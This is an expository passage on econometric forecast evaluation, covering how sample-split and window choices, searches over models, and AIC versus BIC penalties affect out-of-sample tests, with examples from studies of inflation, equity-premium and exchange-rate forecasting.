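One forecast can change the score by almost 24 points even if the method performs identically in the other 59 quarters. If errors are normal and their variance is 25 times higher in the crisis quarter, the average squared error over the 60 quarters is about as imprecise, relative to its size, as an average over ten ordinary quarters.

The forecaster might leave out the crisis and report the score for the other quarters. That score measures performance in normal times, which may be what the forecaster needs to know. But choosing which quarters to exclude after seeing the errors gives the forecaster another way to get a favourable result.

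### Choosing the split point

Moving the split point changes both which quarters are evaluated and how much data the first forecasts use. The previous section showed that, for one predictor, the reduction in the sum of squared errors is about σ² times the difference between the rise in its squared t-statistic during the evaluation period and log(T/m). Suppose the predictor's t-statistic is 0.5 after 30 quarters, 1.4 after 60, 0.6 after 90 and 1.5 after all 120.

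| Split point | Number of forecasts | Out-of-sample R² | p-value for that split alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 30 | 90 | 0.7% | 0.09 |
| Quarter 60 | 60 | −0.7% | 0.32 |
| Quarter 90 | 30 | 5.3% | 0.035 |

The full-sample t-statistic of 1.5 has a two-sided p-value of 0.13. A forecaster who reports only the last split would have a respectable score and a significant test result, while one who splits the sample in half would conclude that the predictor doesn't help.

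Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculate how often searching over sample splits produces a false finding. They compare a benchmark with a larger model whose extra predictors are useless, and try every split between 10% and 90% of the sample. They use the correct critical value for each split, so any excess false findings come from the search alone.

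| Nominal significance level | Chance that at least one split is significant, one extra predictor | Five extra predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 14.8% | 22.0% |
| 10% | 25.8% | 38.0% |

In the running example, this search would cover the 97 split points from quarter 12 to quarter 108. If the tests were independent, at least one would almost certainly be significant at the 5% level. The actual chance of at least one significant result is much lower because the evaluation periods overlap, but it is still about three times the nominal 5% with one extra predictor and more than four times with five.

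When the extra predictor is useless, the smallest p-value most often comes from a late split, 80% to 90% of the way through the sample. Searching that range alone raises the rate of false findings from 5% to more than 10%. In the running example, these splits leave 12 to 24 quarterly forecasts, so a few lucky ones can decide the result.

A real predictor, by contrast, is harder to detect with a late split. In the running example, the test's signal-to-noise ratio is about three times as high if the evaluation starts after 12 quarters instead of 108. If a real predictor is strong enough, the smallest p-value is very unlikely to come from a late split. A result that is significant only over the last few years of a sample therefore deserves more suspicion than one that holds over a long evaluation period.

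These calculations assume that the relationship between the predictor and the target is constant over time. If a predictor has only recently become useful, a late split may be the only one that shows it. But luck can produce the same pattern, so the forecaster would need a reason to expect the change, such as a new policy regime.

Hansen and Timmermann also provide a test that accounts for searching over splits. It compares the smallest p-value across all the splits with a stricter threshold. With one extra predictor and a search from 10% to 90% of the sample, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.013 to be significant at the 5% level. The p-value of 0.035 in the example above would not be significant even at the 10% level, which requires a p-value below 0.029.

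They apply the test to monthly returns on the S&P 500 from 1926 to 2010. The default spread (the difference in yield between lower-rated and top-rated corporate bonds) seems to predict returns if the evaluation starts between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but earlier and later starts give no significant result. Its smallest p-value is 0.034, which rises above 0.10 after adjustment for the search. The dividend yield's smallest p-value is below 0.001 and remains significant after the adjustment.

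Hansen and Timmermann's second application is closer to the running example. They forecast monthly US inflation from its own last two values, then add four factors that summarise 131 economic series. Their data run from 1960 to 2007, and they try evaluation start dates from 1973 to 2004. The p-value is close to one for the earliest starts, falls below 0.10 for starts between 1980 and 1982, after a change in US monetary policy, and fluctuates for later starts. A researcher who began the evaluation in the 1980s could easily have concluded that the factors help. The smallest p-value is about 0.02, which is not significant at the 5% level after the adjustment. When they discard the data from before 1983, in case the policy change had altered the relationship, the smallest p-value is 0.035, which is not significant even at the 10% level after the adjustment.

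### Twenty-one predictors, every split

In *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, Kolev and Karapandza (2017) examine how much the split matters for 21 predictors of the equity premium by calculating the Clark–West statistic for each predictor at every split from 5% to 95% of the sample. Fifteen of the predictors come from Welch and Goyal's study, and six are measures of investor sentiment, such as the number of companies going public and their average first-day returns.

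The results vary so much with the split that a researcher could find evidence for or against predictability by moving it. Many of the traditional predictors work well for some splits but not others. Five of the six sentiment measures work well for hardly any splits. The exception is the share of equity in new securities issues.

Kolev and Karapandza suggest plotting the p-value for every possible split. They also combine the splits into one test, using either the average or the largest of the Clark–West statistics. To find the critical values, they generate 9,999 artificial samples in which returns are unpredictable and repeat the calculation on each. The combined tests broadly agree with ordinary full-sample tests, which fits Diebold's argument for comparing models on the full sample.

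The same approach can account for a search over predictors as well as splits. In a joint test of all 21 predictors, Kolev and Karapandza reject the hypothesis that none of them predicts the equity premium. They present this as contrary to Welch and Goyal's results, but the Clark–West statistic tests whether the predictors contain information, whereas Welch and Goyal mainly asked whether an investor could have used them to make better forecasts.

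### Choosing the window length

A forecaster who uses a rolling window faces a similar problem, because the window's length is also a choice. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, list exchange-rate studies that use windows of 93, 120 and 216 months or 42, 45, 59 and 104 quarters. Most studies report results for only one length.

In simulations with 200 observations, Rossi and Inoue tried every window from 30 to 170 observations and kept the most significant result. At a nominal 5% level, this produced false findings in 17.5% to 25.3% of samples, depending on the kind of test. Trying only five window lengths still produced false findings in more than 13% of samples. The problem persists in large samples because the windows still cover different fractions of the data.

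A test that uses a single window may also miss a predictor that worked for only part of the period, if the window is the wrong length. Rossi and Inoue therefore calculate the test for all window lengths from 15% to 85% of the sample and use either the largest statistic or the average, with critical values that account for trying many windows.

Rossi and Inoue applied this to monthly exchange rates from 1973 to 2008, using a no-change forecast as the benchmark. With a 120-month window, a model based on differences in interest rates beat the benchmark significantly for Canada and Italy. A model based on the rules that central banks use to set interest rates did so for Canada and the United Kingdom. When they allowed for all window lengths, the evidence for the models became stronger, even with the stricter critical values. The models did best with short windows, which suggests that the relationships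 had changed over time.

The critical values for these tests may still be too low for some economic data. Kolev and Karapandza simulated a predictor that behaves like the dividend–price ratio, which changes very slowly and whose movements are closely correlated with returns. Even with 1,200 observations, Rossi and Inoue's average test gave false findings in 9.8% of samples and their maximum test in 13.3%, instead of the intended 5%. Many quarterly series also change slowly, so a forecaster with 120 observations should check published critical values on simulated data like their own before relying on them.

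### Picking the best of several methods

Comparing selection methods on the same held-back quarters has a similar effect. Each score is partly luck, and the method with the highest score is likely to have had more luck than the others.

Suppose a forecaster compares ten methods, all with a true R² of 5% and a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. The scores are correlated, because the methods forecast the same quarters and often choose the same predictors. If the scores are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of r, the expected best score is

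$$5\%+1.54\times5.7\%\times\sqrt{1-r},$$

where 1.54 is the average of the largest of ten independent standard normal draws.

| Correlation between scores | Expected best score | Upward bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8% | 8.8 points |
| 0.5 | 11.2% | 6.2 points |
| 0.8 | 8.9% | 3.9 points |
| 0.95 | 7.0% | 2.0 points |

With a correlation of 0.5, the winning method seems more than twice as good as it is. Its expected score over the next 60 quarters would again be 5%.

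The best score can be positive even if none of the models has predictive value. Suppose the forecaster tries ten models, each with a different set of three useless predictors. Each model has an expected score of −3.5%, but the best of the ten averages about +2.8%. A positive score is usually considered impressive because estimation error pushes useless models below zero, but that reasoning no longer applies after a search of this size.

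Choosing the method with the highest score can still be sensible if the forecaster has to use one of them. The bias affects the reported accuracy and need not make the choice worse than random, but the choice may not be much better than random either. Suppose one method's true R² is two percentage points higher than another's. If each score has a standard error of 5.7 points and their correlation is 0.8, choosing the higher score on the held-back data picks the better method about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

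### Tests that allow for the search

The econometrician Halbert White proposed the "reality check" in 2000 to test whether the best of many methods really beats a benchmark. The forecaster calculates each method's average reduction in squared error relative to the benchmark. They then create many artificial evaluation periods by drawing blocks of neighbouring quarters at random from the real one, using the same quarters for every method. This preserves the correlations between methods and, within each block, the correlations over time.

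Next, the forecaster subtracts each method's original average from its artificial results, so that no method has a true advantage over the benchmark. The largest average in each artificial period shows how well the best method could do by luck. If the best method's real result exceeds 95% of these values, that result is significant at the 5% level.

The reality check requires results for every method tried, including those the forecaster abandoned. It also treats every method as exactly as good as the benchmark, even those that performed terribly. Adding many poor methods with erratic errors can therefore raise the threshold for significance so that a good method fails the test. Peter Hansen's 2005 refinement, the test for superior predictive ability, divides each method's average gain over the benchmark by its standard error and reduces the influence of methods that are clearly worse than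 the benchmark.

The model confidence set, introduced by Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason in 2011, compares forecasting methods without a benchmark. The forecaster tests whether all the methods are equally accurate. If the test rejects this, the forecaster removes the worst-performing method and tests the rest again, stopping when the remaining methods do not differ significantly in accuracy. In large samples, the final set contains the best method with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. When the data contain little information, the set should be large, and reporting it is more honest than naming a single winner.

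All three procedures have low power in short samples. In the running example, with a standard error of 5.7 points, a single method chosen in advance needs a score of about 9.4% to be significantly better than zero in a one-sided 5% test. If its true R² is 5%, it reaches that score about 22% of the time. For the best of ten methods whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold rises to about 14%. Any one method with a true R² of 5% reaches this threshold about 6% of the time. Even if all ten methods are that good, the chance that at least one reaches it is only about 27%.

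A model confidence set would often keep all ten methods. If two scores have a correlation of 0.5, their difference also has a standard error of 5.7 points, so they would have to differ by about 11 points to be significantly different in an ordinary two-sided test, even before correcting for the number of comparisons.

These figures use a normal approximation, which can be poor when the models nest the historical mean. Nesting can also violate the standard conditions for the reality check, as it can for the Diebold–Mariano test. Kolev and Karapandza avoid this problem by simulating data without predictability and re-estimating the models on each simulated sample, which takes much more computation.

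### Does holding data back still protect against overfitting?

In *Can Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons Help Prevent Overfitting?*, Todd Clark (2000) tested how well held-back data help prevent overfitting when a forecaster has already searched for predictors. He simulated a target that depended only on its own previous value, along with 3 to 20 useless candidate predictors. The search started with all the candidates and repeatedly dropped the least significant one until all the rest were significant at the 10% or 5% level.

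With ten candidates, 100 observations and a 10% level, this search kept at least one useless predictor in about 70% of samples, and with 20 candidates in 92%. Clark then used further observations and four tests to compare the selected model with one that had no extra predictors. Two of the tests compare forecast accuracy. The other two check whether the larger model's forecasts contain additional information, and are built from the same products as the Clark–West test. The table shows how often each test, at a nominal 5% level, wrongly supported the selected model in the samples where the search had kept a useless predictor.

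| Test | Selected on earlier data, 20 forecasts | Selected on earlier data, 100 forecasts | Selected on all data, 20 forecasts | Selected on all data, 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, t-test | 5% | 2% | 22% | 41% |
| Accuracy, F-type test | 12% | 5% | 41% | 52% |
| Information, t-test | 8% | 7% | 30% | 54% |
| Information, second test | 20% | 15% | 51% | 64% |

Most of the tests had error rates fairly close to 5% when the search used only the earlier data, however many candidates there were. When the search used all the data, they wrongly supported the selected model in 22% to 64% of these samples. In that case, a longer evaluation period made the problem worse, because predictors were selected partly for their chance fit to the observations in that period, and a longer period contained more of them.

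Clark found similar results using 19 real quarterly US economic series from 1959 to 2000 as predictors and an artificial target that none of them could predict. At the 10% level, the search kept at least one useless series in 87% of samples. With 135 quarters for selection and 27 for evaluation, the four tests then wrongly supported the selected model in 4% to 14% of those cases.

This protection also means that real predictors can be missed. In another simulation, one of the ten candidates was real and explained about 5% of the variance left after accounting for the target's previous value. With 100 observations and a 10% level, the search kept this predictor in 71% of samples, often along with useless ones. With 20 held-back observations, the tests then detected predictive value in only 15% to 53% of those samples, depending on the test, so the real predictor survived both steps in about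 11% to 38% of all samples. With 100 held-back observations, this rose to between 25% and 58%, but that required 200 observations in total.

Clark could not recommend a single best split. Keeping more data for evaluation made the final test more powerful but left less data for finding the right predictor. The best split depended on the test, the number of candidate predictors and the sample size.

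A forecaster can also control false findings without holding back data. In Clark's simulations, dividing the significance level by the number of candidates kept the overall error rate near its nominal level. The stricter OCMT threshold uses the same idea, and EBIC's extra penalty has a similar effect. This correction uses every observation to look for predictors, but the forecaster has to know how many candidates the search covered.

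Hansen and Timmermann argue in their comment on Diebold that held-back data offers protection because estimation error puts large models at a disadvantage on new observations. The disadvantage is smaller for models with few predictors. It should also be smaller for methods such as the lasso that shrink their coefficients, because their forecasts stay closer to the mean. Hansen and Timmermann call out-of-sample tests "no panacea" and say that the tests' reliability depends on the extent of the search, the sample size and the complexity of the models.

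Cooper and Gulen (2006), in *Is Time-Series-Based Predictability Evident in Real Time?*, show how a large enough search can make out-of-sample tests unreliable. They took three sets of stock-return data from earlier studies and tried every combination of the available predictors, several window lengths and, in one dataset, 13 countries. This gave 508, 1,533 and 39,897 forecasting models. Each model used only past data, and a hypothetical investor bought stocks when the model predicted that they would return more than Treasury bills.

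In the first dataset, the best model would have turned one dollar in 1973 into $40.03 by 1998, compared with $18.99 for holding the S&P 500 throughout. The worst would have produced $5.68. Both models used a ten-year window and two predictors each. Between 8% and 22% of the models in this dataset were significantly successful at the 5% level, depending on which of four performance measures was used. The range was 53% to 78% in the second dataset and 1% to 5% in the third.

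Cooper and Gulen then replaced the predictors with random numbers. After one search through the combinations, the best random model showed 40% to 96% as much apparent predictability as the best model with real predictors, depending on the data and the measure. After 15 to 20 searches, the figure was between 65% and more than 100%. If twenty researchers each ran one search using worthless predictors, the best of their results could therefore show much or all of the predictability found with the real ones.

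This is consistent with Clark's simulations, where the search ended before the evaluation began and the forecaster used the held-back data to test one selected model. Cooper and Gulen chose the winner by its performance during the evaluation period. Their choice of model therefore used future data, even though re-estimating the coefficients at every date kept that data out of each forecast.

A forecaster can follow Clark's procedure and still get results that look too good because of other people's earlier searches. Suppose the 60 candidates in the running example came from published studies that used the same 120 quarters. Some are on the list because they predicted well in quarters 61 to 120, so those quarters are no longer fully out of sample. Neither the reality check nor EBIC can correct for this unless the forecaster knows which other variables researchers tried and discarded.

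Cooper and Gulen tested how much of the apparent predictability remained when they chose the predictors, assets and window lengths at each date using only past performance. In two of the three datasets, they found no evidence of predictability. In the third, the forecasts showed only a marginal ability to beat the market, and only if trading cost nothing.

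## Which score is safer if the truth is not sparse or keeps changing?

BIC works best when a few predictors with constant coefficients account for everything predictable in the target. If many predictors each matter a little, BIC drops most of them. A model chosen with a lighter penalty, such as AIC's, can then forecast better, and shrinking all the coefficients towards zero may do better still. Out-of-sample R² penalises large models less than BIC does, but it is too noisy to be a safe alternative when it comes from one split of a short sample. If relationships change over time, either score can favour a model that forecasts worse than other candidate models.

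### Twenty weak predictors

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, work out when a predictor with expected t-statistic ψ is worth keeping. Leaving it out adds about ψ²σ²/T to the expected squared forecast error, while estimating its coefficient adds about σ²/T, so keeping it gives the better forecast on average if ψ is above 1. The forecaster sees only the estimated t-statistic, whose square averages ψ² + 1. At the break-even point this average is 2, which is AIC's threshold for the squared t-statistic.

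Suppose 20 uncorrelated predictors in the running example each have an expected t-statistic of 1.5. Together they explain 27% of the target's variance, and an F-test of all 20 would almost always be significant. But each has only a 25% chance of passing BIC's threshold of 2.19, so BIC keeps about five. Chance inflates the average t-statistic of those five to 2.8, nearly twice the expected 1.5.

The table shows how much error each rule adds to the unavoidable σ², leaving out the small error from estimating the intercept. In the last column, the forecaster also has 40 useless candidates to choose from.

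| Rule | Real predictors kept, out of 20 | Added error, 20 real candidates | Added error, 20 real and 40 useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 0 | 0.38σ² | 0.38σ² |
| BIC | 4.9 | 0.36σ² | 0.42σ² |
| AIC | 10.7 | 0.26σ² | 0.45σ² |
| Keep every candidate | 20 | 0.17σ² | 0.50σ² |
| Keep every candidate, with the best common shrinkage | 20 | 0.12σ² | 0.21σ² |

When the only candidates are the twenty real ones, keeping them all forecasts better than the mean does. BIC achieves 7% of that improvement and AIC achieves 55%. Adding 40 useless candidates makes both rules worse than the mean, with AIC slightly worse than BIC. A lighter penalty, such as AIC's, therefore helps only if enough of the candidates are real.

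Shrinkage does best in both cases. The last row shows the result of multiplying every least-squares coefficient by the same number, 0.69 with 20 candidates and 0.43 with 60. A forecaster would have to estimate that number, so the actual gain would be smaller.

Out-of-sample R² is more favourable to the model with all twenty real predictors than BIC is. With a half-way split, the model's expected out-of-sample R² is about 4%, by the exact formula for normally distributed predictors. On typical data, its AIC is about 21 lower than that of the mean, but its BIC is about 35 higher. The out-of-sample result is unreliable, though, because the model would have a negative score in roughly 40% of samples.

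### Why a penalty of two suits a dense truth

Shao (1997), in *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection*, explains the conflict between AIC and BIC by comparing each criterion with the error it should minimise. Let L be the average squared difference between a model's fitted values and the true means of the target. For a model that leaves out something real, and a penalty of λ per coefficient, Shao shows that in large samples

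$$\frac{\text{RSS}}{T}+\frac{\lambda\sigma^2k}{T}\approx\text{constant}+L+\frac{(\lambda-2)\,\sigma^2k}{T}.$$

With λ = 2, the last term disappears, and the model with the lowest score also has about the lowest error. With BIC's penalty of 4.79, that term adds 0.023σ² for each coefficient. For the twenty weak predictors, this totals 0.47σ², more than twice the improvement in accuracy from including them all.

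The approximation breaks down for models that contain every real predictor. These models differ only in how much noise they fit, and AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter is too light to rule out the unnecessarily large ones. AIC therefore overfits when a finite model is true, although Ritei Shibata showed in 1980 and 1981 that it is efficient when none is. Ching-Kang Ing and Ching-Zong Wei later extended the efficiency result to forecasts of the same series used for estimation.

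Shao also gives an example in which BIC makes the wrong choice even with unlimited data. Suppose the observations fall into groups of fixed size, and the forecaster must decide whether each group has its own mean. The evidence that the means differ grows with the number of groups, but the number of coefficients grows just as fast, and BIC penalizes each coefficient more heavily as the sample gets larger. The probability that BIC chooses a single common mean therefore approaches one, even if the group means differ.

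In Findley (1991), in *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC*, the larger model has only one extra coefficient. The target's mean fades slowly towards zero:

$$y_t=\frac{a}{2\sqrt t}+e_t,$$

where the errors have a variance of 1. The forecaster chooses between predicting zero and predicting a constant. However long the sample, the constant's expected t-statistic stays at about a, while BIC's bar keeps rising. BIC almost certainly chooses zero in the end, although the constant predicts a new copy of the data better whenever a is above 1.

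The number of coefficients can be a poor guide to a model's estimation error, as another of Findley's examples shows. One model forecasts a series from one of its past values, and the other uses two different past values. None of the three has any predictive value. The one-coefficient model can still have the larger estimation error, because dependence in the series makes some coefficients much harder to estimate than others. In one case, its error was about five times as large as that of the two-coefficient model. Findley generated 1,000 random series of this kind, and 577 of them allowed such a reversal. AIC does not solve this problem, because it also applies the same penalty to every coefficient. In the case with the fivefold difference, it would choose the better model only 17% of the time.

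### Can one rule do both jobs?

In 2005, Yuhong Yang proved that no selection rule can combine BIC's consistency with AIC's minimax-rate optimality for estimating a regression. A rule is minimax-rate optimal if its worst-case error, over all the true relationships under consideration, falls as fast as possible as the sample grows. The result also covers rules that set their penalty from the data.

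When one predictor is in doubt, a consistent rule has to keep raising its bar without limit as the sample grows, so that a useless predictor eventually never passes. But leaving out a real predictor whose expected t-statistic is close to the bar can then add more and more error relative to σ²/T. With AIC, the worst-case added error is about 1.65σ²/T in a sample of any size. With BIC, it is 2.9σ²/T for 120 observations and 5.3σ²/T for 12,000. BIC's worst-case added error still shrinks as the sample grows, but more slowly than AIC's.

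Despite Yang's result, a rule can be consistent if the true model is finite and efficient if it is not, as long as the truth stays fixed while the sample grows. The minimax standard is harder to meet because it allows a different worst case at each sample size.

Hsu, Ing and Tong describe several such compromises in *On Model Selection from a Finite Family of Possibly Misspecified Time Series*. In 2007, Ing and Yang separately proposed similar procedures that apply BIC to part of the data and then to all of it. The forecaster keeps the model if BIC selects it both times and otherwise uses AIC, because a change in the selected model means the truth may be too complex for any finite model. Later proposals include an index of how close to finite the true model appears to be, and cross-validation to choose between AIC and BIC.

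The guarantees for these procedures are for large samples and would be less reliable in a search through 60 candidates. Even if only three candidates had predictive power, ordinary BIC would usually select different useless predictors from 60 quarters of data than from 120. The 2007 rule would then switch to AIC even though the truth was sparse.

Hsu and colleagues propose a criterion for choosing from a fixed list of models. For each model, it estimates the error that would remain with the best possible coefficients and the error from estimating those coefficients. Among the models with the smallest remaining error, it picks the one with the smallest estimation error. It addresses Findley's objection by measuring estimation error from the data instead of counting coefficients. It also allows for the correlated errors that arise when forecasting several periods ahead. The criterion is asymptotically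 efficient whether or not the true model is on the list.

### Are economic relationships sparse?

The best-known evidence against sparsity comes from Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*. They estimate a model that can be either sparse or dense. Each coefficient has the prior distribution

$$\beta_i\sim\begin{cases}N(0,\sigma^2\gamma^2)&\text{with probability }q\\0&\text{with probability }1-q,\end{cases}$$

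and the data determine both q, the share of predictors that matter, and γ², which controls how strongly the model shrinks their coefficients. A small q means a sparse model.

They applied it to six well-known datasets on US economic activity, growth across countries, the equity premium, differences in returns between stocks, crime rates, and court rulings on the taking of private property. Only the crime data clearly favoured a very small q. In the others, models with more than a handful of predictors did better, and the more predictors a model included, the more it shrank their coefficients. The data were much less informative about which predictors belonged in the model. The flexible model also predicted better than sparse ones in out-of-sample tests on all six datasets.

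Giannone and colleagues treat every value of q as equally likely, which gives every model size the same prior probability. Full-strength EBIC also gives every model size the same prior probability, yet it strongly favours small models because it doesn't shrink the selected coefficients and so can limit overfitting only by excluding predictors. Giannone and colleagues note that a method without shrinkage will find sparsity almost by construction.

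They also tested their model on simulated data with 200 observations and 100 candidates, of which 5, 10 or all 100 affected the outcome. When the predictors explained 25% or 50% of the variance, the estimates of q were usually close to the truth. When they explained only 5%, the most common estimate was near zero, so the method would tend to overstate sparsity. The lasso, with a theoretically recommended penalty, vastly overstated sparsity when all 100 predictors affected the outcome. A short list of selected predictors is therefore poor evidence that only a few matter.

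Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, reply that the model of Giannone and colleagues is biased towards density. When they reran it on five of the six datasets, some of the predictors it included had coefficients tightly centred on zero. In the equity-premium data, for example, two predictors had inclusion probabilities of 46% and 44%, but their coefficients were about as likely to be negative as positive. The model seemed unable to distinguish between excluding a predictor and including it with a negligible coefficient.

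Fava and Lopes then added two columns of random numbers to each dataset. The model included these columns only 1.6% and 3.9% of the time in the crime data, but between 12% and 21% of the time in two other datasets, and it did poorly at excluding them in the remaining two. Replacing the normal distribution with a t-distribution, which allows for a few larger coefficients, made the model more selective, but neither version did very well in their simulations.

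This is a good reason not to read q as a count of the predictors that matter. It is weaker evidence for using a sparse model, because Fava and Lopes could not identify a clear sparse set in most of the data either. Whether a coefficient is zero or negligible also matters little for forecasting. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) supports their point about priors, finding that conclusions about sparsity in models of several economic series depend strongly on the prior assumptions.

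The answer also depends on how the forecaster defines the predictors. Suppose a single common factor, such as the overall state of the economy, drives both the target and all 60 candidates. A model that uses an estimate of that factor is sparse because it has one predictor, but the same model written in terms of the original series is dense because the estimate is a weighted average of all 60. *L2-relaxation for Economic Prediction* (2025) presents a forecasting method for dense regressions of this kind.

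A sparse model can still forecast well when the truth is not sparse, since a few series can stand in for the rest. According to *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, a 2008 study found that the lasso predicted about as well as ridge regression, but its choice of predictors was unstable. A forecaster could therefore trust the lasso's forecasts more than its list of predictors.

In *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues used 122 monthly series to forecast US inflation, the running example's target, from 1990 to 2015. The best methods did not impose sparsity. Ridge regression did better than the other linear machine-learning methods, especially at short horizons, and random forests, which average many decision trees, did best at most horizons. Mean squared error fell by up to 30% relative to standard forecasts based on inflation's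 own history.

Part of that gain comes from nonlinearity, which neither BIC nor out-of-sample R² measures when all the models are linear. Medeiros and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by fitting a linear regression to the variables that the random forest selected, and a random forest to the variables that a version of the lasso selected. Both beat the full random forest one month ahead, but not at longer horizons. Factor models did worse than the other machine-learning methods, so a few common factors do not fully explain the success of the dense methods.

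Recent studies differ on how much sparsity helps. *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (2026) averages over many models to explain differences in returns between assets. A prior that favoured small models made its pricing less accurate, though still better than that of earlier models. *Bayesian inference of sparsity in stable vector autoregressive processes* (2026) uses 20 quarterly US series, with 156 quarters for fitting and 40 for evaluation. Without an explicit stability requirement, its two dense priors gave only unstable models, while its sparse prior gave only stable ones. Sparsity can therefore help control a model with very many coefficients, even if the truth is not exactly sparse. In the simulations of *Combining Shrinkage and Sparsity in Conjugate Vector Autoregressive Models* (2020), sparsity improved estimates most when the truth was very sparse and the sample was short.

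A forecaster with fewer candidates than observations can test for sparsity. *The Fragility of Sparsity* (2023) compares a sparsity-based estimate with one from ordinary least squares on all the variables. If sparsity holds, the two should differ only by chance, so a significant difference is evidence against it. With 60 candidates and 120 quarters, the least-squares estimates would be imprecise, so the test could easily miss a failure of sparsity.

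### When relationships change

BIC scores a predictor on its average performance over the whole sample, while out-of-sample R² measures only the improvement in fit after the split point. The table applies the earlier approximations to three predictors whose coefficients changed after quarter 60.

| t-statistic, quarters 1–60 | t-statistic, quarters 61–120 | t-statistic, all quarters | Effect on BIC | Effect on out-of-sample R² |
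|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.8 | Improves | Worsens |
| 0 | 3 | 2.1 | Worsens | Improves |
| −3 | 3 | 0 | Worsens | Worsens |

Choosing by BIC keeps the predictor that has stopped working and leaves out the one that has started to work. Out-of-sample R² leads to the right choice for both if the recent relationship continues. Neither score detects the predictor whose effect reversed, because the early data in an expanding window cancel out the later data.

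Even with the right predictor, forecast error also depends on which quarters are used to estimate its coefficient. If the second row's t-statistics reflect the true coefficients, leaving the predictor out adds 0.15σ² to the expected squared error for quarter 121. Estimating its coefficient on all 120 quarters gives about half the current value and adds 0.046σ², while estimating it on the last 60 adds 0.017σ².

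Information criteria have the advantage in stable data, but Kilian and Inoue prove that when the models ignore structural change, both information criteria and out-of-sample comparisons may select a model with a strictly higher prediction error than the best candidate. Having more data from a relationship that no longer holds does not help the forecaster identify which model will work next.

Changes in the target's average level cause a different problem, because they make the historical mean a poor benchmark. Suppose inflation is unpredictable, but its mean falls by one standard deviation after quarter 60. The historical mean adjusts slowly, so forecasting with the average of the latest 20 quarters, without any predictors, would give an out-of-sample R² of about 23%. A model with a high score in such a period may only have adapted to the new level, so the forecaster should also compare it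 with a recent average.

Testing for breaks in the coefficients is not a reliable way to find out whether forecasting performance has changed. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, points out that performance can change when the coefficients don't, and vice versa. For example, a predictor with a constant coefficient might explain 20% of the target's variance. If the predictor's standard deviation halves and the error variance stays the same, that share falls to about 6%. Rossi therefore recommends measuring accuracy over shorter periods instead of relying on one average.

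Her survey includes several cases where the average would be misleading. Oil prices helped predict stock prices in the 1970s but later lost their importance. The variables that would have helped forecast the recession of 2007–09 were different from the ones that worked in normal times. Professional forecasts of US inflation were too low in the 1970s and then too high for two decades.

### When the predictors themselves jump

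A predictor can move to a new level while its relationship with the target stays constant. Castle and colleagues study a target that depends on two predictors, one of which suddenly jumps by four standard deviations. In the published version, *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, they calculate the expected squared forecast error with 50 observations, relative to always keeping the predictor that jumps. The forecaster knows that predictor's new value, as in the running example. At this sample size, BIC's threshold for keeping a predictor is almost the same as that of a 5% significance test, and AIC's corresponds to a 16% test.

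| Rule | Useless predictor (ψ = 0) | ψ = 1 | ψ = 2 | ψ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drop it | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.93 | 5.58 |
| Keep it if significant at 5% | 0.72 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 1.10 |
| Keep it if significant at 16% | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.02 |

With the jump, the break-even point is still close to ψ = 1, but mistakes in either direction raise the error much more. Dropping a predictor with ψ = 2 raises it by 93%, compared with 6% without the jump. Keeping a useless predictor also does more harm, because the jump multiplies the error in its estimated coefficient.

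Castle and colleagues conclude that their results support AIC for forecasting in conditions very different from those for which Akaike derived it. They add that irrelevant variables can worsen forecasts if their levels shift. In simulations with more predictors, loose selection worked best when the relevant predictors shifted, but a forecast from the target's own past was almost always better when only irrelevant predictors shifted. The argument for AIC is therefore much weaker with 60 candidates, most of them perhaps irrelevant, than in the two-predictor case.

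If the forecaster must also predict the predictors, an unforeseen jump causes such a large error that the choice between the models hardly matters.

### How much history can a complex model use?

Estimating a large model accurately takes many observations, but older observations may come from a time when the relationship was different. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* divides a model's prediction error into error from what the model cannot represent, error from estimating it with limited data, and error from changes in the relationship over time. A longer training window reduces the second but can increase the third.

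In one of its examples, a coefficient drifts by η each period. For a linear model estimated on w periods, the part of the error bound that depends on the window is proportional to

$$\frac1w+w\eta,$$

leaving out constants. The best window is then proportional to 1/√η, so if the drift becomes four times as fast, the best window is half as long. A more flexible model needs a longer window to control its estimation error, which exposes it to more drift. When the drift is fast enough, the simple model forecasts better even though it cannot represent the true relationship exactly.

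The same pattern appeared in monthly forecasts for 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. During all three recessions in that period, a linear ridge regression fitted to the latest 64 months beat a random forest fitted to the full history in more than half of the industries.

The study then tested a procedure that chooses the model and the window together. It compares candidates in pairs on their recent errors, chooses separately for each pair how far back to look, and eliminates the losers. Its average out-of-sample R², measured against a forecast of zero, was 4.9%, about 0.6 percentage points (14%) higher than the best result from a fixed window. In the 1990 recession, its R² was 2.7%, compared with 0.9% for the shortest fixed window and negative values for the medium and long ones. In 2008, its advantage over the best long window was only 0.2 percentage points.

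The study estimated its models on daily data, so even a short window contained many observations. A forecaster with 120 quarters of data has only 20 observations from the latest five years, too few to estimate many coefficients or compare many models reliably.

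## What have published comparisons of selection methods found?

In published comparisons, out-of-sample R² and information criteria agree only loosely. In a study of US inflation that reports both, the method with the lowest BIC also forecast best one quarter ahead, but the second-best forecasts came from a method whose BIC was no better than that of a model without predictors. For stock returns, models chosen by BIC forecast worse than the historical mean, while averages of many small models forecast better than the mean. Forecasters must choose between today's BIC and past forecast errors as a guide to the next forecast, but almost no study tests which is better.

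### Inflation one quarter ahead

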